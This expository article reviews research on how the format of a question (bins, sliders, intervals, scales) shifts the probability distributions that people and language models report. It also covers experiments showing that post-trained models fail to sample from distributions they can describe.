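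## Experiments on people: bins, sliders and intervals

People answered questions in most of these formats long before language models did. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have asked them to spread probability over ranges of inflation, vote shares and football scores. Some researchers have asked the same question in two formats and compared the answers, which often differ. The reasons people's answers differ are worth testing in models.

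### Counters and sliders

In the Distribution Builder, a person sees a row of ranges and clicks to place a fixed number of counters in them, as in the histogram format. In the SPIES method (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), each range has a slider, and the person moves the sliders until the percentages sum to 100. In both methods the person gives probabilities for the same ranges, so someone with the same belief should give the same answer in each, apart from rounding.

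Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared counters with sliders in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. In the first study, 1,276 people saw the fuel economy of 50 cars and then rebuilt the distribution from memory, 630 of them with counters and 646 with sliders. Other studies used states' COVID testing rates, heart rates and songs' danceability scores, and several of these studies appear on the poster *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*

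Counters usually gave more accurate distributions than sliders. One error measure Hu and Simmons report is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of a reply and the true cumulative curve. In the first study, the average gap for symmetric distributions was 0.15 with counters and 0.18 with sliders. For right-skewed distributions, where most values are low and a few are much higher, sliders did better, with an average gap of 0.19 against 0.21 for counters. These differences are small compared with the gaps themselves, so most of the error did not come from the choice between counters and sliders.

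Slider users were more likely to begin with the lowest range, and they put too much probability there. This causes less error when most of the true values are low. In the tenth study, some participants got the sliders in reverse order. With the order reversed, the sliders' average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.18 for left-skewed distributions and rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for right-skewed ones.

A language model states a distribution one range at a time. Unless it works out the numbers beforehand, it is like a slider user who always starts with the first range listed. Listing the ranges from high to low would repeat the reversed-slider test on a model.

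### Confidence after building a distribution

In earlier experiments, people who spread probability over ranges implied wider 90% intervals than people who stated an interval directly, and the researchers concluded that building a distribution reduces overconfidence. Hu and Simmons offered another possible explanation, that people who see eight ranges may feel obliged to assign some probability to each, even those they consider impossible. This would widen the implied interval without any change in belief.

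*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023) reports ten studies of the question in its title. Participants typically made a best guess, and then some of them built a distribution. In some studies, another group gave a 90% interval instead. Everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence in the guess. In the second study, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses came within five points of the result 37.7% of the time, but on average they put that chance at 60.5%. Fans who built a distribution gave an estimate 4.3 percentage points higher than fans who did neither task. In the third study, 1,816 people answered questions about other respondents' preferences, and building a distribution raised the estimate by 3.4 percentage points compared with giving an interval. The fourth study, with 1,213 people, found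 no effect. Over all ten studies, building a distribution usually raised confidence, apparently because allocating the probabilities reinforced what people already believed.

Yet in most of the studies that compared intervals, the intervals implied by the distributions were still wider than the ones people stated. Participants who built distributions therefore looked less confident by one measure and more confident by another. In the second study, willingness to bet on a guess correlated with the direct confidence measures (0.28), but almost not at all with the width of either kind of interval. A model whose distribution over bins is wider than its stated interval may likewise be no more cautious when it acts.

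### Bins against scenarios

Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, asked the same American households about inflation in two formats. Their survey ran in November 2020, when inflation was 1.2%, and their main comparisons use roughly 7,000 respondents. The bin question listed ten ranges, from inflation of 12% or more down to deflation (falling prices) of 12% or more, and asked respondents to assign a percentage to each. The scenario question asked respondents to give their own low, medium and high inflation rates, then divide 100 points among the three.

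On average, households expected inflation of 2.5% with bins, 4.1% with scenarios and 3.6% when asked for a single number. These averages give less weight to outliers. The typical standard deviation within one person's distribution was 4.0 points with bins and 1.4 with scenarios. The two formats differed most on the probability of deflation, which was up to 33.5% with bins and 1.3% with scenarios. Boctor and colleagues had already dropped everyone whose single-number forecast was below −1%, so few of the remaining households can have expected substantial deflation.

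About 30% of respondents put some probability on all ten ranges, including deflation of more than 12%, which last happened in 1921. The bins also cut off high expectations, because anyone who expected 20% inflation could only choose "12% or more". When a respondent's single-number forecast rose by one point, the mean of the scenario distribution rose by 0.61 points and the mean of the bin distribution by only 0.11.

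Boctor and colleagues prefer the scenarios, but these are also flawed because a quarter of respondents effectively gave one inflation rate with certainty. That pulls the typical standard deviation down. The right figure for these households' uncertainty could well lie between 1.4 and 4.0 points, but the survey can't establish it because nobody knows what the respondents really believed.

### Five formats with a known target

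Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, avoided this problem by giving people a belief before eliciting it. About 3,600 participants watched an animation of 100 invented local election results, each shown for half a second. The results were drawn from a known distribution that was either symmetric or skewed and had either a large or a small variance. Each participant then described likely results in one of five formats. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average elicited distribution and the true one (0 if they are identical), summed over the four cases. The last column comes from a separate survey of 500 people about Donald Trump's share of the vote in 2020.

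| Format | What people had to give | Mismatch | Standard deviation, Trump's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manski | Most likely value, own lower and upper bounds, a probability for each bound | 0.28 | 5.4 points |
| Quantiles | Median and quartiles, then a check | 0.65 | 7.5 points |
| Bins and Balls | 100 balls placed in ranges | 0.91 | 13.1 points |
| Wide interval | Most likely value, probabilities of less than 40% and more than 60% | 1.31 | 17.9 points |
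| Narrow interval | The same with 45% and 55% | 1.48 | 16.3 points |

The two formats in which people chose their own values were the most accurate, while the three with ranges or thresholds set by the researchers gave distributions that were too wide. The formats ranked in nearly the same order for the real election, where the choice of format could more than triple the apparent uncertainty. A standard deviation of 17.9 points would make vote shares below 30% or above 66% fairly common, but no major-party candidate in recent decades has come near either figure.

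In the quantile format, people saw their own quartiles and were asked whether a result was equally likely to fall into each of the four parts. In the skewed case with a large variance, the mismatch was about half as large with this check (0.47) as without it (0.98). Leemann and colleagues found overconfidence only in the quantile format, and even there it wasn't general. A user could add the quartile check to a prompt as one extra question.

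### Partition dependence

Both surveys found too much probability in places that the respondents would hardly have mentioned themselves. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain this through partition dependence: the probability people give to an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed options and then adjust too little toward what they believe. If the question has n ranges and k of them make up the event, a simple version of the account is

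stated probability = (1 − λ) × believed probability + λ × k/n,

where λ is the weight that remains on equal shares.

The forecaster in the measles example believes that there is an 8% chance of more than 200 cases, however the question is asked. If λ is 0.3, the forecaster states 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 20%, or 11.6%, with the example's five ranges. If the asker splits "over 200" into three ranges, making seven in all, the stated probabilities for those three add up to 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 3/7, or 18.5%. With a yes/no question, which has two options, the forecaster states 20.6%.

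The household survey fits this account surprisingly well. Five of its ten inflation ranges covered deflation, so equal shares would give deflation 50%. If the scenario figure of 1.3% were the true belief, a λ of about two thirds would produce the 33.5%. The ranges were symmetric around zero, so equal shares would also give a mean of zero, which would explain why the bins lowered expected inflation. For unemployment, the bins instead raised the average from 8.8% with scenarios to 10.5%, closer to the roughly 11% that equal shares would give. But some respondents seem to have confused deflation with inflation, so λ may be below two thirds.

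Fox and Clemen demonstrated the effect in five studies, with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. The wording of a question can produce the effect even without a list of options. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated experiments of this kind with 603 people. They found the effect in most scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original work and did not appear consistently in two of them.

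Random error could produce much the same pattern. In the model of *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and they miscount each case with probability d. The average estimate for an event of probability p is then (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 5%, the average estimate for an 8% event is 12.2%. If people judge three parts of that event separately, their estimates add up to 7.2% + 3 × 5%, or 22.2%, on average. The estimates for an event and its complement still sum to 100% on average, as they do in experiments.

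Rescaling such noisy estimates for n ranges to sum to 1 gives exactly the form of Fox and Clemen's pull, with λ = nd/(1 + (n − 2)d). This weight grows with the number of ranges, from 22% for five to 28% for seven when d is 5%. An experimenter could therefore tell noise from a starting point of equal shares by varying the number of ranges and checking whether λ stays fixed.

Changing the bins can also mislead people who use professional forecasts. In 2014 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters replaced ten one-point bins for one inflation measure with ten half-point bins. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) warns that a careless reader could attribute the effect of the new bins to the inflation target the Federal Reserve had announced in 2012.

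### Producing an interval and judging one

People are usually far too confident when they state 90% intervals, and many more than a tenth of the true values fall outside them. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that this overconfidence almost disappears when people judge the probability that the same intervals contain the true value. In principle, people should draw on the same belief whether they are given a probability and asked for an interval or given an interval and asked for its probability.

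Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, attribute the difference to people's reliance on small samples. Suppose someone estimating a country's population can recall the populations of five similar countries. To judge a given interval, the person counts how many of the five fall inside it. This share is noisy but correct on average. To produce an interval, the person uses the spread of the five values, which is on average smaller than the spread across all similar countries.

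The size of the error follows from a short calculation. If n remembered values and the unknown one all come from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest. The unknown value therefore falls between the lowest and highest remembered values with probability

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The range of five remembered values contains the true value 67% of the time. A person who treats that range as a nearly certain interval will therefore be wrong a third of the time, even though every remembered fact is correct. It takes 19 values to reach 90%. Judging how likely the interval is to contain the true value helps only if the person recalls new cases, since the original five all lie inside it.

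The same arithmetic applies when a user asks a model for a number in five separate calls and treats the lowest and highest answers as a safe range. Even if the calls were perfect random draws from the model's belief, a sixth draw would fall outside that range a third of the time. The intervals that models state are often too narrow as well, but that alone doesn't show that they come from small samples.

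### The same changes on language models

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model for histograms of the same quantity while varying the number or width of the bins, or whether the end bins are open-ended. The closest experiments vary the scale on which the model gives a single number.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions and then state their confidence as a whole number. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Gemini wrote 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Dai and Wang then varied the number of steps in the scale and scored how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 meaning that the confidence used all the available information. Every model did best on a scale from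 0 to 20, though GPT-5.2 improved only modestly, from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95.

Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts replies above 90% or 95% of the scale as "high confidence". With the 90% cutoff, only a reply of 10 qualifies on a 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 qualify on a 0–20 scale.

Changing the range gives clearer evidence of a format effect. When the scale ran from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), the models' answers still clustered near the top. A 95 is 95% of the way to certainty on the usual 0 to 100 scale but only 87.5% on this one, so a model that still writes 95 is stating lower confidence even though only the scale has changed.

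In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Qwen3-14B simulated survey respondents and answered numerical questions either with any number from 0 to 100 or by choosing from 0, 10, 20 and so on. The fixed values concentrated the answers around a few points, while free answers gave smoother distributions. Both formats underestimated the human mean, so the choice of format affected the shape of the distribution more than the size of the underestimate.

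Other experiments compare a scale with a yes/no answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had three language models judge whether one business model was better than another, 20 times in each format. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No", but leaned toward yes when it used a five-point scale or gave a probability. Those replies don't fit any single belief, although o4-mini was fairly consistent on the same statement.

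*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested five models, again playing survey respondents, on 210 value statements. Ratings from 0 to 10 implied support in 74.5% of cases, compared with 60.7% for yes/no answers. Support was also lower than on the scale when the models answered with 1 and 0, whichever digit meant support, so the words "yes" and "no" weren't the whole cause. In a second task, on whether headlines were positive, the models strongly favored the word "No". The share of positive judgments was 23% when "Yes" meant positive and 59% when "No" did.

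*Prompting for Policy* (2025) cites earlier work that found ordering and labeling biases in models' survey answers. Choosing one option is a different task from spreading probability over an ordered list of ranges, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the reversed-slider test on a model. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* splits a population into finer groups and checks whether the estimates for the groups add up to the estimate for the whole, but it keeps the answer options the same.

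Testing for partition dependence would need only two versions of one prompt, each repeated in many separate calls. For example, a model might put the probability of more than 200 measles cases at 11.6% with five ranges and 18.5% with seven. Dividing the difference of 6.9 points by the change in equal shares (3/7 − 1/5) would give a λ of 0.3, and the formula would then yield an underlying probability of 8%. A third version, with another number of ranges, would show whether λ is stable enough for this correction.

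### What a shared effect would show

If a model turned out to be partition dependent, it could have learned this from people, since its training texts include survey results and forecasts that contain the human bias. If it did, the effect should be strongest for familiar questions, such as those with the standard inflation ranges, and weaker for quantities and ranges that no survey has used.

A model's habits in writing numbers could produce the same result without any human-like reasoning. A model that never writes less than 5% next to a listed range will give a tail at least 5% when the tail is listed as one range and at least 15% when it is split into three. The strong preference for a few round numbers in Dai and Wang's experiment makes this plausible. Asking for counts out of 1,000 instead of percentages would help test this explanation.

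The ranges may also carry information. A respondent who sees five ranges for deflation could reasonably infer that the survey's designers consider deflation possible, and a model could do the same. The shift would then be a response to evidence, though very weak evidence if the designers use the same ranges every year. This explanation would gain support if the shift disappeared when the prompt said that a program had picked the ranges at random.

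Similar behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) makes the same point about cognitive biases in models generally. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for a more specific pattern and finds that when models judge the same probability repeatedly, their answers vary most for middling probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as the leading sampling account of human judgment predicts. But any estimate confined between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near the ends, so quite different processes would produce a similar pattern.

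Even when models have learned from human text and are playing human respondents, they may not respond to format as people do either. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to say yes in a yes/no format than on a scale. The models shifted toward no instead. A correction estimated on people may therefore have the wrong sign for a model.

The finding that knowledge weakens partition dependence in people may be the most useful one to test on language models. If a model's λ is small for quantities it knows well and large for obscure ones, the amount its probabilities shift between two sets of ranges would indicate how uncertain it is. If λ is the same for both, the shift comes only from the format.

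## Experiments in which the right distribution is known

When two formats elicit different distributions, we can tell which is wrong only if we know the right distribution. Leemann and colleagues supplied one to people. With a language model, the experimenter can write the distribution into the prompt or ask about a fair coin or die. The only remaining uncertainty is the outcome of the draw, so if the model's answers don't follow the distribution, the cause must be the model or the format.

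### One draw per call

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a distribution and asked for one draw from it. They made each request 200 times, in separate calls at temperature 1, and counted the answers.

| Options | Requested shares | Shares in 200 calls (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 5 | 100% | 100% |
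| A or B | 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| Three options | 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 1 or 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| Five options | 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% for the first |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 20% each | 94% for one number |

The instructions did affect GPT-4o's answers, but they didn't make it mix A and B. It never gave 2, 3 or 4 when the prompt ruled them out, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the shares of A and B, it went from 200 As and no Bs to 200 Bs and no As.

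In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 calls for each value of p. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ones stayed near zero until p reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%. The other seven models behaved similarly. At exactly 50%, the outcome depended on a model's bias toward particular words. Gemini strongly favored "sun" over "moon" at that point, but it never answered "sun" when the target probability for "sun" was 49%.

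As in the election example, this is the right behavior for guessing the outcome. The models may therefore be guessing the most likely outcome when the prompt asks for a random draw. That can't be the whole explanation, because all outcomes in a uniform distribution are equally likely.

### Favorite numbers

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniform random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Only 15 different numbers appeared in 200 calls, where a true random generator would produce about 87. Forbidding 42 didn't help much, since 52% of the answers were then 37. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, the model picked 7 in 97% of calls. Its decimals between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.11, well below the 0.29 of a uniform distribution.

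Token probabilities show the same preferences. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a fair coin, and both gave "heads" a probability over 0.99. When asked to roll a die, both models answered 4 every time. Adding "fair" to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's probability for the 4 only from 0.96 to 0.92 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.3 to 0.59, further from the correct one sixth.

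Some of these favorites are probably common in the training texts, but the order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and they chose "up" most often. When "up" and "down" came first in the list, the models tended to choose "left" and "right".

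A numerical test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) is closer to how people use repeated sampling for estimates. Six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, with heights that were supposed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too high, but the standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. Anyone who estimated the spread from these samples would have underestimated it by a factor of about 2 to 11.

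### What a higher temperature can do

A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities, so it might bring the answers closer to the 70/30 target. To see how much flattening this would need, Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's token probabilities for A and B. The logit for A was 14.75 nats higher than the logit for B, which made A about 2.5 million times as probable (a gap of g nats makes one option e^g times as probable as the other). At that ratio, 200 calls had practically no chance of producing a B.

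In a 70/30 distribution, the gap should be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Temperature divides the gap, so the right setting solves

14.75 / T = 0.85,

which gives a T of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting the gap is still 7.4 nats, and B would turn up about once in 1,600 calls.

Even if the interface allowed a temperature of 17, the reply would rarely be A or B, because that temperature also raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. A token 40 nats below A would have about a tenth of A's probability, and with 50,000 such tokens, nearly every reply would be nonsense. Gu and colleagues tested temperatures up to 10. The answers still didn't fit the targets, and more of them were malformed as the temperature rose.

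No single temperature would suit all the targets. For the three options with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap between the top two was 3.75 nats, which requires a temperature of about 7, while the five-option target requires at least 56. If two options should be equally likely, no finite temperature can remove a gap between them. A habitual preference for A does not fully explain the gap. Without any target in the prompt, it was 6.5 nats, so the instruction to give B 30% of the time made B less likely.

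An analyst who can read the token probabilities has more freedom than someone who samples, because they can ignore every token except the valid answers and rescale those. Meister and colleagues did this in a test with a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads, but the token probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated value. Rescaling them with a fitted temperature reduced the gap. But fitting the temperature requires questions with known answers, and the differences between Jang and colleagues' targets suggest that a temperature fitted on some questions may not suit others.

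In the same test, the model came much closer to the stated probability when it wrote 30 flips in a row or gave the distribution directly. Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They measure how much larger the error is for the 30 listed draws than for the distribution the model describes, so their gap doesn't involve separate calls.

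### Ten prompts for the same five targets

Jang and colleagues then tried to correct this tendency in GPT-4o through prompting. They used five target distributions: the numbers from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, and a two-peaked and a skewed distribution over five options. The table shows the total variation distance from the target, averaged over the five targets.

| Prompt | Mean distance |
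| --- | --- |
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's own lopsided frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apologizes for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Describes the failure as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 shuffled example draws | 0.50 |
| Asks for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Spells out a sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
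| Asks for 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities, from which a program draws | 0.03 |

The first eight prompts ask for one draw per call, and none came close to the target distributions. The last two succeeded on every target. Jang and colleagues classify both as describing the distribution, although the 20 draws are listed samples. Because the program made 200 draws from each stated distribution, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.04, so the stated distributions may well have been exact.

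The failure of the sampling algorithm is the most informative. The model had to think of a random number u between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, answer A if u was below 0.7. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its values of u averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it always answered A. With the numbers from 1 to 5, the answer matched the rule in only 37.5% of calls.

Gu and colleagues put a new random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked Qwen3 models to turn it into a draw. Models with 4 billion or more parameters produced digits that passed a test for uniformity, and those with 8 billion or more could produce a normal distribution. The bias returned when a model had to choose its own starting number for a random number generator.

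Without a random number in the prompt, the network has to give the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to produce a 70/30 split. When the prompt includes a random number, each call has one correct answer, and the network can give it a probability close to 1. Models seem to be much better at this second task.

### The effect of post-training

Base models, which haven't been through post-training, sample better than post-trained ones. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on the five targets. The mean distance rose with post-training, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were not good samplers either, as all three missed both of the uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. On the 70/30 target, however, the post-trained Llama did better than its base model,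 with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15.

Mistral's developers describe its post-training as imitation of example replies, without learning from human preferences, so reinforcement learning from human feedback can't be the only cause of the error. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the error grew with each stage of post-training. The mean distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after imitating example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after training on rewards for answers that a program can check. Because each stage builds on the last, we can't tell from these figures how much damage each kind of training would do alone.

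Extra training in general doesn't cause the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained further on a vast amount of text, mostly code, without instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

One weakness of the comparison is that the prompts differed. Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first, and those could have helped them sample. A further experiment removed this difference. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the post-trained model's, multiplied the result by a factor α and added it back to the base model:

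θ = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base).

At α = 0 this gives the base model, at α = 1 the post-trained one, and at α = 1.25 a model moved a quarter further in the same direction. Every version got the same prompt with examples. For Qwen2.5, the mean distance was 0.198 at α = 0, 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. For the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training, the distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. About three quarters of Qwen's original gap remained with the same prompt, and the rest may have come from the chat format or the missing examples.

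Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities when they asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9. The base model of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained model gave one digit 66%. In the OLMo 3 family, the base model's probabilities were again fairly even, and the reasoning model gave "3" a probability of 69%.

Training on single replies might do this because, as Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds*, an individual random draw has no correct answer. A grader who sees one reply of "B" can't tell whether the model would answer B 30% of the time or always. If the grader likes A even slightly better, the model gets the highest reward by always answering A. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of replies for their overall mix, but they haven't tested whether this works.

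### Why listed samples look better

Zhao and colleagues compared listed samples with separate calls on a larger scale. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, once in a single reply and once in 1,000 separate calls. The median model's lists passed a statistical test of fit for 7% of the distributions, and the best model's lists passed for 40%. With separate calls, ten models passed for none, and the eleventh passed only for a weighted coin. A list can fail the test and still be roughly right, because for continuous distributions the test rejects a sample whose cumulative curve is more than about 7 percentage points from that of a reference sample.

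The lists do better because later draws can correct for earlier ones. Yang and Zhang saw this when they asked for two answers in one reply, with ones requested 49% of the time. The first answer was almost always 0 and the second almost always 1, so half the answers were ones, close to the target, although neither position was random. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that a list of one draw did as badly as a separate call. For a fair coin, the distance to the target fell from 0.45 with one flip to zero with two, since one head and one tail match the target exactly.

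Gu and colleagues tested the same mechanism without a list. They made a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro for each draw but included all the earlier draws in the prompt. The model came reasonably close to a uniform distribution over the digits and tended to avoid values near the previous draw. When the prompt contained only the most recent draw, strong biases returned, and the answers jumped between 1 or 2 and 7. So the improvement depends on having the earlier draws in context, whether in the prompt or in the same reply.

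But a balanced list is not a random sample. GPT-4o's lists of 20 numbers from 1 to 5 contained each number exactly four times, which happens in about one random list in 300. In ten lists for the same target, the numbers also came in nearly the same order. For the coin, the model mostly alternated between heads and tails. Yang and Zhang asked for lists of ten answers with 1s 15% of the time. With random sampling, about 18% of such lists would contain three or more 1s, but the models' lists mostly contained exactly one, and 98.8% of Qwen 3's contained none.

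Ten lists of 20 draws carry little more information than one list if they all follow the same plan. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply, because the 200 draws aren't independent. An entry taken from a list is a random draw only if the user picks it at random. Gu and colleagues found that lists from a normal distribution always began within a very narrow range, so taking the first entry is especially bad.

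As in Lei and Cooper's joint replies, token probabilities inside a list can misrepresent the uncertainty. *D-Models and E-Models* recorded these probabilities at every step while models listed draws from a nearly flat distribution over nine numbers. Llama 3.1's probabilities missed the target by an average of 0.19 per number, close to the roughly 0.20 that complete certainty about each next number would give. Its finished lists still fitted the target fairly well. Mistral Small's probabilities missed by only 0.05, so it came much closer to actually sampling from the target. Two models can thus write equally good lists even if only one has suitable token probabilities.

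When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for increasingly long lists of draws from a normal distribution, the fit improved at first and then got worse, markedly beyond 1,000 draws. Gu and colleagues also saw long lists that repeated every ten entries or had the wrong number of draws.

Listed samples weren't always better. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, tested the first LLaMA models, which had no post-training, and found that independent draws matched the right distribution better than lists did. This fits the evidence on post-training, because a base model's token probabilities have less error for a list to correct. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had a larger error. The comparison between draws and lists wasn't entirely even, because Renda and colleagues computed the independent draws from the unaltered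 token probabilities but generated the lists at a temperature of 0.8 with a repetition penalty, and both settings change the distribution.

The most favorable results for models as samplers also come from asking for lists. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models the observed frequency of each outcome and asked for a set of new samples. Some of the larger models matched the frequencies closely. This is useful for generating realistic data sets, but it doesn't show that the same models would match the frequencies if asked for one sample at a time.

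### Rejecting draws in words

The wording of a request also affects how closely the answers match the target distribution. Xiao and colleagues asked models for zeros and ones at 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between the target and the share of ones was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a one, and 0.12 when it gave both probabilities. Always choosing the likelier answer would also give a gap of 0.25. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help.

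Xiao and colleagues then adapted a classical method, rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. A program proposes a value x from a distribution Q, and the sampler accepts it with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M Q(x)),

where P is the target and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Suppose ones should come up 70% of the time and the program flips a fair coin. Then M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The sampler accepts every one, and accepts a zero with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or 43%. Of the accepted values, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43), or 70%, are ones.

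In verbalized rejection sampling, the language model decides whether to accept each proposed value. Llama's total error over the 101 targets fell from 19.81 with direct requests to 6.08 with this method, or from 0.20 to 0.06 per target. Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.03 per target. The error of the three other models also fell, in most cases by more than half.

This is surprising at first, because accepting 43% of the zeros is itself a random choice with an unequal probability. But the program's coin already makes the proposals half zeros and half ones, so an error in the model's acceptance rate has a smaller effect on the result. If the model accepts 63% of the zeros instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, the share of ones is 61% instead of 70%, an error of 9 points. If it accepts everything, the result is 50/50, which is still closer to the target than 100/0.

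Some of the gain came from the prompt's wording. When the proposed value was always one, so the program added no randomness, the summed error was 11.86, well below that of direct requests. But the models often calculated the acceptance probability wrongly, and when the prompt told them to calculate it correctly, the error without the coin went back up to 18.45. With the coin it was 7.36, so the outside randomness gives the more dependable improvement. A program that can flip a fair coin can also draw from a 70/30 distribution, so the user needs the model only to state the probabilities.

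### Newer and reasoning models

Jang and colleagues repeated their main tests on five other models. On the same five targets, a plain request for one draw gave mean distances of 0.29 (GPT-5.4), 0.35 (Gemini 3 Flash), 0.39 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.47 (both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B), compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. Every model succeeded when it wrote a list of 20.

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than its predecessor. In one run on the 70/30 target, it gave the more likely answer 77% of the time. Asked for numbers from 1 to 100, it produced 59 different ones, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly perfect on the fair coin, with a distance of 0.055, but not on the other targets.

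Reasoning before answering adds some variation to a model's answers but doesn't make them match the target distribution. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, still failed every test of fit, although their written reasoning often described the target correctly.

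Gu and colleagues also tested models on a task in which predictability helps an attacker. A security agent chooses one of four servers to inspect, and is told to choose each with equal probability because an attacker is watching. An attacker who knows how often the agent inspects each server picks the one it inspects least. This strategy succeeds 75% of the time against a uniform choice. Over 1,024 calls, it would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

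When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models use Python, the models called its random number function, but the results were nearly identical from call to call, probably because each new session started from the same seed. The draws became reliable only when the prompt told the model to set the seed, for example from the current time, and the model did so. None of these studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may have continued the improvement seen in GPT-5.4.

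### How much is copying?

When a prompt says that A should come up 70% of the time and B 30%, a model can describe the distribution by copying two numbers. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier than sampling and regard this difference as the point of the comparison, since people who simulate surveys rely on sampling. This is a fair answer if the question is which format to use, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that the model "knows" a distribution it can't sample from. The evidence that models fail to sample is therefore stronger than the evidence that they know the distribution.

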